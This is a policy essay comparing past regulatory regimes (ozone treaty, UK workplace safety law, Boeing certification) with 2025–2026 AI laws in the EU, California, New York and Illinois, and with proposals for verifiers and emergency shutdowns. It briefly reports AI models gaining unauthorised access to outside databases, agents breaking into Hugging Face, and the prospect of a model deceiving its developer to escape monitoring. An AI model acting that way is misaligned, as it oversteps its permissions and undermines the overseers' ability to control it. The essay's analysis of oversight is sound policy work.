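Halons, which put out fires, received no exemption for 1994 because the members found that most uses had alternatives and that existing stocks could supply the rest. Asthma inhalers did receive exemptions, because patients needed a propellant and companies had yet to develop and license replacements. Those exemptions shrank as new inhalers reached the market, and the last ended around the middle of the 2010s.

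Many of the specialists worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, a conflict of interest much like that of an auditor paid by the company it audits. The conflict seems to have done less damage here than in auditing. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the industry experts much of the credit for the treaty's success, because they solved practical problems while assessing alternatives. Companies with a substitute to sell also had a reason to say it worked.

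The procedure worked less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers injected into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop using it for most purposes in 2005. The members had written a looser test for its exemptions, under which a use could qualify if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption". Chemists couldn't determine whether a grower's lost income amounted to a significant disruption, so governments bargained over it. The United States obtained an exemption for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 use, and its exemption didn't fall to about 1 percent of 1991 use until 2016. An AI law that let experts exempt "important" uses of a forbidden model would probably lead to similar bargaining.

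The Montreal Protocol has worked very well. The United Nations' scientific assessment of 2022 found that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty bans. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty isn't the only reason for this progress, since some companies were already working on substitutes. One group of substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut those too.

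In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production, which meant that somebody was cheating. Other scientists used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. Investigators did not need permission to enter a factory, because they could measure the gas in the air far from its source.

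### As far as is reasonably practicable

British workplaces before 1974 had many specific safety rules. A committee under Lord Robens, a former head of the National Coal Board, counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations. In its 1972 report, the committee said the system's most basic fault was that there was too much law. Managers and workers had come to think of safety as the inspectors' job, and the rules gave little guidance when a factory installed a machine that nobody had foreseen.

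The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 replaced that approach with one broad duty, though many of the old regulations stayed in force for years. Every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and must also protect members of the public whom its work might endanger. The Act works much like the principles-based regulation used by British financial regulators. Employers first decide what the duty requires, inspectors can order improvements or stop dangerous work, and courts make the final decision.

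The phrase already had a meaning. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall, a judge explained that an employer had to weigh the risk against the cost, time and trouble of preventing it. The employer could skip a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. As a formula, the employer must act unless

cost > k × reduction in the chance of death × value of preventing a death,

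where k is greater than 1. Suppose a machine guard costs £5,000 and lowers the chance of a death by 1 in 1,000. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the guard is worth £2,000, and a plain comparison would reject it. If k is 3, the limit rises to £6,000, and the employer must fit the guard.

Judges supplied the idea of gross disproportion, and officials supplied the values of k and the £2 million. Parliament put neither figure in the Act, so it left much of the political choice to unelected people. It did put the burden of proof on the employer, who must show in a prosecution that it could not reasonably have done more.

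In 1974, 651 employees died in accidents at work, a rate of 2.9 per 100,000. In the year to March 2025, the Health and Safety Executive, the regulator the Act created, counted 124 deaths, even though the modern figure includes the self-employed. The rate had fallen by nearly nine-tenths, to 0.37 per 100,000.

It is hard to say how much of this fall the Act caused. Deaths were already falling before 1974, and Britain has since lost nearly all its coal mining jobs and most of its factory jobs. The national totals don't separate out the effect of that shift, but invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose that in 1974, 40 percent of employees worked in dangerous industries with 6 deaths per 100,000, and the rest worked in safer ones with 0.8. The overall rate was then about 2.9. If only 20 percent now work in the dangerous industries, and the two rates have fallen to 1.2 and 0.16, the overall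 rate is now 0.37.

If people had changed jobs but no industry had become safer, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.84, which accounts for about 40 percent of the actual drop. If every industry had become safer but nobody had changed jobs, the rate would have fallen to 0.58, so job changes would account for only 8 percent of the drop. Both calculations are legitimate, and by either one, most of the improvement in this example happened within industries. But better machines and faster ambulances would have contributed to that improvement alongside the law.

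The accident figures also leave out slow harms. More than 2,000 people a year in Britain still die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes decades after someone inhales it. Most of them breathed in the fibres before the Act could have helped, but the general duty didn't end the use of asbestos either. The government later banned the blue and brown kinds in 1985 and the white kind in 1999.

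Britain added further requirements to the general duty where disasters were possible. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in June 1974, weeks before the Act became law, and the government later wrote special regulations for sites that could cause a major accident. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and this became law in 1992. Factories have enough small accidents for inspectors to see which employers are careless. Frontier AI is much more like an oil platform, which may look safe for years before a disaster, so the regulator needs to see the operator's reasoning in advance.

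### Boeing checks Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for decades it has let selected employees of manufacturers make some findings on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing ran its own unit for this work. The unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45, according to the final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020.

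When work on the 737 MAX began, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. These plans set out how the company would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. Regulators usually keep more of the work at the start of a project and hand it over as they gain confidence, which makes sense if the design stays the same.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could move the tail to bring the nose down. In the original design it acted only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to agree, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees and act on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing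 to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing didn't send the FAA's engineers a revised safety assessment, and key FAA officials didn't know how powerful the MCAS software had become. That year the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, although most had never heard of the system. Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the change look small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

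A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and American airlines didn't fly it again until the end of 2020.

Delegation alone does not explain all 346 deaths. After the first crash, the FAA's own engineers estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and its officials decided the risk was tolerable for the few months Boeing needed to work on new software, so they let the aircraft keep flying. American airlines had also become very safe over a period when delegation was in use throughout.

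Delegation failed here because the FAA decided what to delegate using information that only Boeing could keep up to date. The FAA could have reviewed MCAS itself, but it didn't know there was a reason to. A regulator that chooses which questions to examine needs to hear about every important change, and a company has the least reason to report the changes that would bring extra scrutiny.

Congress addressed this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for pressuring them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The law also limits delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA has checked the company's assumptions about how people will behave. Congress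 kept delegation because replacing 1,500 specialists would have been expensive and slow.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, so the accident is little evidence for or against the new certification rules. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production and increasing inspections. In September 2025 the agency began letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft again.

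### What carries over to AI

The Boeing case applies most directly to AI, because frontier developers also know far more than their regulators and change their systems after the first safety assessment, sometimes by adding new tools rather than retraining. An AI law could require developers to report any change that increases what a model can do or removes a safeguard, and to repeat the relevant tests before release. The verifier would need a way to discover unreported changes, such as access to the developer's internal records.

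The ozone treaty offers a good model for exemptions. Its expert panel could answer a narrow question about substitutes, and governments then publicly took responsibility for the decision. The treaty also shows that a ban is much easier to adopt when substitutes exist. A ban on AI models that help people make pathogens will meet little resistance if developers can remove a model's knowledge of pathogens without making it worse at medicine, but will be much harder to defend if they can't.

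AI changes faster than any of these technologies did, which weakens the case for copying fixed numerical limits. A human embryo at 14 days is at the same stage of development in 2026 as it was in 1990, so Parliament could leave the limit unchanged for decades. Anyone can count an AI model's training calculations too, at least roughly, but better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power each year. A limit of 10²⁵ calculations would permit more dangerous models over time unless somebody kept lowering it. Tightening the limit by vote, as the treaty does with its deadlines, seems more suitable than setting a number that only a new Act can change.

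The hazards were also easier to measure. Scientists can work out how much ozone a kilogram of each chemical destroys compared with a kilogram of a standard CFC, and laboratories in different countries will get similar answers. Evaluators have no such agreed measure for AI models, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Inspectors can count deaths at work every year, and two crashes within five months exposed MCAS. A law against AI catastrophes would produce such figures only if it failed. Secret training would also be harder for a neighbouring country to detect than secret CFC production, which releases gas that can be measured across borders.

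Three of the cases involved skin cancer, fatal accidents and plane crashes, which people broadly agreed were harms. AI has some hazards of that kind, but people disagree about others, such as lost jobs. One might conclude that the middle position can work only for the agreed hazards.

In the British debate over embryo research, some members of the Warnock committee thought that destroying an embryo was gravely wrong at any age, while many scientists thought it was not wrong at all in the first days. Neither side persuaded the other, but Parliament voted for a 14-day limit that both could check, and research went on under it for more than three decades. A legislature can therefore settle a dispute about AI without resolving the moral disagreement if it can find a limit that both sides can verify, though nobody has yet found one for AI that is as simple.

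## How do today's AI laws divide the work?

No AI law in force sets a limit as easy to check as counting to 14. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that cover frontier models, but their legislators left most decisions about danger to others. The table compares those laws, the White House's voluntary accord with six technology companies, and a proposal California's government published in November 2026. The "safety bar" is the level of safety a system must reach.

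| | Who forbids? | Who sets the safety bar? | Who judges a given system? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | EU legislators, for a few practices | Legislators in outline, standards bodies in detail | Usually the developer | National authorities |
| EU, general-purpose models | Nobody | The developer, guided by a code of practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The European Commission |
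| California, SB 53 | Nobody | The developer | The developer | Nobody, though the state can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody | The developer | The developer | Nobody, though the state can seek fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Nobody | The developer | The developer, then a yearly auditor | Nobody, though the state can seek fines |
| White House accord | Nobody | The developer | The developer and its auditor | The developer |
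| California's 2026 proposal | The state could limit AI that builds AI | The state | Licensed verifiers | State officials, in an emergency |

### Europe's standards

The EU's AI Act has a short list of prohibited practices in Article 5 and a much longer set of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. The legislators wrote these duties as essential requirements. A developer must manage risks, examine its data for bias, keep records, let people oversee the system and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify that level. It also requires that any remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but sets no threshold.

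Since the 1980s, EU legislators have set the goals of product laws, for toys, lifts and much else, and left private standards bodies to work out what those goals mean for particular products. In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to do the same for AI. A joint committee drafts each standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

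Publication gives the standard some legal force. A developer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must prove in some other way that its system is accurate enough and its data good enough. Few companies will want to do that when they could follow a published checklist.

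The presumption is especially valuable because most developers of high-risk systems assess their own products. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, but even their developers can usually skip outside assessment if they have applied the standards in full. So the committee that writes a standard also affects whether anyone outside the company examines the system before it goes on sale.

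Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights.

A technical choice can settle a question of rights. In an invented example, a program assesses 100 men and 100 women for a job. Of these, 50 men and 30 women are qualified, perhaps because fewer women had the chance to train. If the program picks all the qualified people and only them, it selects 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. It meets a standard that requires equal selection rates for qualified men and qualified women, but fails one that requires equal rates for all men and all women. To select 40 percent of each group, it would have to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women. An engineer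 can calculate these rates, but choosing which must be equal means deciding what equality requires. Hadfield and Clark raised the same objection to international standards on bias.

The people making these choices come largely from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the joint committee's members. The EU pays for consumer groups and trade unions to take part, but the national standards bodies vote.

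The committee doesn't have the final word. The Commission can refuse to publish a poor standard, a court can find that a system which followed one still broke the law, and the EU's ordinary discrimination law applies whatever the standard allows. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled, in a case about toy safety, that the public interest required the Commission to release harmonised standards to people who asked for them. That helps citizens who want to read a standard before objecting to it. But a rejected job applicant still has to find out that a program was involved, obtain evidence about it and then overcome the presumption, so in most cases the committee's choice will probably stand.

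### A late committee and a postponed law

The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025, and the standards bodies missed that date. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish the main standards by late 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so developers would have had to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy before anyone had published a specification of it.

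In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The regulation that added the two newest bans to Article 5 also moved most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts to 2 August 2028. It entered into force six days before the original start date.

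Late standards helped delay most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months. The private committees writing them had no power to change the law, but legislators had made its rules hard to use without the standards. Several governments had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and companies had lobbied for more time. The Act lets the Commission write specifications itself if the standards bodies fail, though it would need many of the same specialists.

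Most of the bans in Article 5 took effect on time, and companies could start obeying them without a technical standard. This gives legislatures some reason to finish writing a rule before the date they want it to work.

### The code for general-purpose models

Frontier models come under another part of the AI Act. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

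No European standard yet explains how to do this, so the Commission arranged for a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that decline must show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

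The code requires every signatory with a model above the threshold to examine four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The drafters' list is sensible, but choosing which threats to test for is partly political, and no parliament voted on the list.

The drafters let the developer set the risk threshold. For the biology model, the developer would describe levels of danger, such as saving a trained biologist some time or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. It would explain which levels it would accept and why, test the model, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and send the Commission a report. The Commission can find the developer's reasoning inadequate, but neither the Act nor the code sets the probability of an epidemic at which a developer must hold the model back.

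A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Commission. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or if it thinks a model below the 10²⁵ threshold is as capable as those above it. If the Commission agrees, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ calculations might therefore be subject to the same duties as its slightly larger rival. The small model trained only on genetic data would probably still be exempt, because these duties cover only general-purpose models.

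The panel issues warnings, and the Commission decides how to act on them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models or appoint experts to do so, and make a developer reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which means up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Court of Justice can review these decisions.

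This is still regulation, not central direction, because nobody needs the Commission's approval to build a model. But Hayek would have worried about the Act's definition of systemic risk. It includes harmful effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights, but also on "the society as a whole", a phrase about as open-ended as "the common welfare".

### California holds companies to their word

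Botero and Zweifel-Keegan observe that American state bills on AI in 2025 typically dealt with one or two kinds of harm instead of covering the whole field as the EU did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophes. Brookings describes it as relying on transparency and disclosure rather than limits on what models can do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it the year after he vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, he agreed with that bill's goals but objected that it wasn't based on evidence about how AI was developing.

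According to the California Assembly's summary, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased models and responds to incidents. According to Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law*, it must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight. The requirement on internal use would matter for break-ins like those of 2026.

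The legislature defined a catastrophe, in CalMatters' summary, as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. A legislature should make political decisions of this kind, but the definition leaves out probability. The developer of the biology model would write its own test for help with pathogens and set its own limit. If it promised not to release a model that doubled novices' success rate, and then released one, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million. The developer could release the same model without breaking its promise if it had promised only to "consider" the results.

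A company with yearly revenue of $500 million, just large enough to be covered, faces a maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, or 0.2 percent of its revenue. Publicity may well be a stronger incentive than the fine, since customers, journalists and rival companies can read the framework.

Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or at another frequency they specify, according to Bloomberg Government. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly. The California Legislature exempted both the assessments and the incident reports from the state's public records law.

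The definition of an incident is also narrow. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become more likely. Agents that break into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not meet either description. In September 2026 Newsom asked for advice on extending the duty to all loss-of-control events.

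Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. For example, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

### The first year of SB 53

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, defends SB 53 as a way out of what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A law that makes companies disclose what they know gives legislators better evidence for their next law.

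In the year after California's law passed, dangers that had been hypothetical were documented. Singer and colleagues mention models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. California still had to work out which companies its law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should separate urgent incident reports from trivial ones. Singer and colleagues also want more evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI.

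These recommendations are for making the law work and can't show whether it has prevented any accidents. SB 53 had been in force for only ten months when they appeared, and so far it has mainly produced information. The case for starting with disclosure is much stronger if legislators use that information in later laws than if they stop at the first one.

The careers of people who worked on the study also show how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers now works for Anthropic and another for the state office that receives the companies' reports. Dean Ball, who proposed the voluntary system of private certifiers, advised on the study and has since joined OpenAI. Even if everyone has acted properly, a state that wants independent advice about a handful of companies has to recruit from people those companies also want to hire.

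### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The term "unreasonable risk" would have left much open to interpretation, but a regulator could have used it against a company whose own framework was too weak. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

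MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. The main difference is that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the new American rules.

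Tam describes the audits Illinois requires as compliance audits. An auditor can check whether a company that promised to test its biology model on 60 novices actually tested it on 60. But if the company's framework promises only ten, the auditor can't fail the company for that, because companies still set their own standards.

The Illinois law also does more for employees who notice a broken promise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and brief directors quarterly. New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers. An employee may be the first to know that a company left a failed test out of its records, so these requirements could be as useful as an annual audit.

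OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard made by the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company that operates in every state prefers one set of rules to fifty, and these rules let it write its own framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This support gives accountability duties a firm place in American law, but companies still set the risk threshold.

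### Auditors without audits

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. The state now has rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one.

According to Mondaq, AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only those on it may carry out AI audits in California for compliance with state law. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could bias them. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held major responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for ten years and describe the limits of what they examined.

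SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organization. To qualify, an auditor must show a state agency that it knows how to assess AI risks and choose suitable measurements. It must then report every year on its methods and funding. By May 2027 the agency must publish the conditions for gaining the status and the procedures for losing it.

A developer that hires a verifier gets a small legal benefit in return. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so a judge might treat it as evidence that the company was careful. This is far weaker than the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposed. It seems fairer to victims, who keep their right to sue, but it gives a confident or reckless developer little reason to hire a verifier.

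A good argument for regulating auditors first is that qualified ones are scarce. Illinois has instead given everyone until 2028 to prepare. If California and Illinois both keep to their timetables, auditors recognised in California may do much of the auditing that Illinois requires.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

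The accord includes an outside auditor, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires, but a company can ignore or dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. The accord also isn't a general rule, because it applies only to the six companies it names and not to others that train equally dangerous models. It adds a public promise but leaves federal policy close to laissez-faire.

The federal government tests some models through a small centre in the Commerce Department. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent head and had stopped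 publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think a closer tie to the president might bring it more money.

### California's draft of a fuller system

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November 2026, comes closer to the middle position than any law in force. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich study technology policy and have both served in or advised the federal government, Jason Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter, and Gillian Hadfield is one of the two inventors of regulatory markets. Like regulatory markets, the paper's scheme has the state license private bodies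 to do the detailed work.

The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones. Licensed verifiers would turn these into test procedures and apply them during a model's training, before its release and afterwards. UA.News reports that the verifiers would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. For the biology model, the state would replace the company's own limit with a standard, which might forbid substantial help to novices. A verifier would design the trial and report its findings.

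The proposal also addresses the weakness Gujarat's regulator found in its auditors. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or expertise, and would consider assigning verifiers to developers instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Having the state assign verifiers would remove much of that pressure. According to CalMatters, a surcharge on the fees companies pay their auditors would also help fund public computing power.

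Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would also be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

The boldest recommendation concerns AI that designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap this work, but only once it created a material risk of catastrophe.

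Such a cap would be a general rule if the state announced in advance that no developer may devote more than a set amount of computing power to research that no person has reviewed. Officials who gave one company a higher cap than another because they preferred its plans would be practising central direction. The legislature would have to decide which of these powers to grant, and "material risk" would need a definition.

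### Objections and prospects

AI Special Session's *Newsom* calls on legislators to pass the recommendations, but with the cap in force from the start. It argues that AI moves faster than government, so by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. This is a reasonable worry about a power that depends on somebody recognising a new kind of danger in time. But nobody has much experience of measuring automated research, and a cap at the wrong level might stop harmless work or have no effect. Compulsory disclosure could begin at once and would help the state decide where to set the cap.

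By contrast, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published a month before California's proposal, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That argument is weaker against a standard that describes only the harm and leaves the tests to verifiers.

It is also unclear which companies the baseline would bind. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the Governor of California, refers to standards for all AI companies, while UA.News reports duties for major developers of advanced models. Required, repeated outside testing would be a modest expense for OpenAI but could put a five-person company out of business.

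Even among large developers, a shortage of verifiers could cause the same trouble as the laboratory that tests only four models a year, because whoever managed the queue would decide whose model came out first. The state would do better to license enough verifiers before requiring the tests.

CalMatters notes that the recommendations cover only catastrophic risk and leave out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. The coauthors reply that trained auditors will make it easier to test for other harms later. The narrow scope disappoints people who care most about those harms, but it suits the middle position's division of labour. Anthropic welcomed the proposal for advancing the debate on independent evaluation.

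The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass them within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Wolffe also reports that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development and that Senator Jerry McNerney wants safety standards and compulsory evaluations.

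The legislative calendar made a quick vote difficult. Bills from the old session expired when it ended on 30 November. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026). Becerra has called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and incident reporting.

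The federal government may try to stop the states before they get that far. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the outcome depends on judges or Congress. KPMG (2026) considers it unclear whether the states' laws will survive, or whether letting developers follow federal rules instead will protect those laws. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or at least treat it as a minimum.

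Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none had become law as of Tam's November survey. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 senators it needs to reach a vote. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat's vote, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

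## What happens when a rule does not fit or a case cannot wait?

Whichever of these bills pass, officials will still face cases that legislators did not plan for. A model may become dangerous when no legislature is sitting. A rule may bind so few companies that it works almost like an order to them. A threshold may have been set for the models of two years ago. The easy answer each time is to let an official decide the particular case, but the middle position tries to limit that discretion.

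### Stopping a model at once

California's report of November 2026 proposes letting state officials order a developer to halt a model immediately. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The developer would have to obey at once but could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

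According to CalMatters, the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain its own system, and developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can shut them down. An earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made the largest developers build a "kill switch", as CalMatters reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A 2025 draft of SB 53 called only for developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to the California Assembly.

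According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the intervention envisioned in the report has several layers rather than one switch. If a developer's agents were attacking other companies' computers, officials might first make the developer cut the agents' internet access, then suspend the agents but leave the chatbot running, and stop the whole model only if that failed. A hospital that used the same model to read scans would lose it only at the last step.

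Even the last step wouldn't reach copies that other people had downloaded or stolen. It would also have come too late to stop the Hugging Face break-in, which ended a week before OpenAI worked out whose agents were responsible. The alternative, a lawsuit, is slower still. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the incident in November, four months after it happened.

### How much evidence is enough for one day?

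Evidence in an emergency is usually poor, so officials may switch off a harmless model. How bad that mistake is depends mostly on how long it lasts. The formula for release decisions, p > B/(B + L), can be adapted to show this. If a needless shutdown costs users C a day for d days, and failing to stop a dangerous model costs L, then stopping the model is the better choice when

p > C × d/(C × d + L),

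where p is the probability that the model is about to cause the harm. Say a shutdown costs $50 million a day and the harm would cost $5 billion. A one-day stop makes sense if p is above about 1 percent. A 30-day stop needs about 23 percent. (The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that a shutdown would prevent the harm.)

California's proposal requires compelling evidence for even the shortest stop. This protects developers, but it would probably rule out a one-day stop on a 5 percent chance of disaster, which the formula would allow. A legislature could instead accept weaker evidence for the first day or two and require more for each extension. Officials might then renew short orders out of habit, so a judge should have to approve every renewal. Under the EU's similar rule on live facial recognition, police who start without approval in an emergency must request it within 24 hours.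 California's developers, by contrast, would apparently have to go to court themselves.

The evidence would be better if the state's licensed verifiers had already tested the model and sent officials their full findings. The later inquiry could also discourage careless orders, though less so if the Office of Emergency Services were investigating its own advice on the order.

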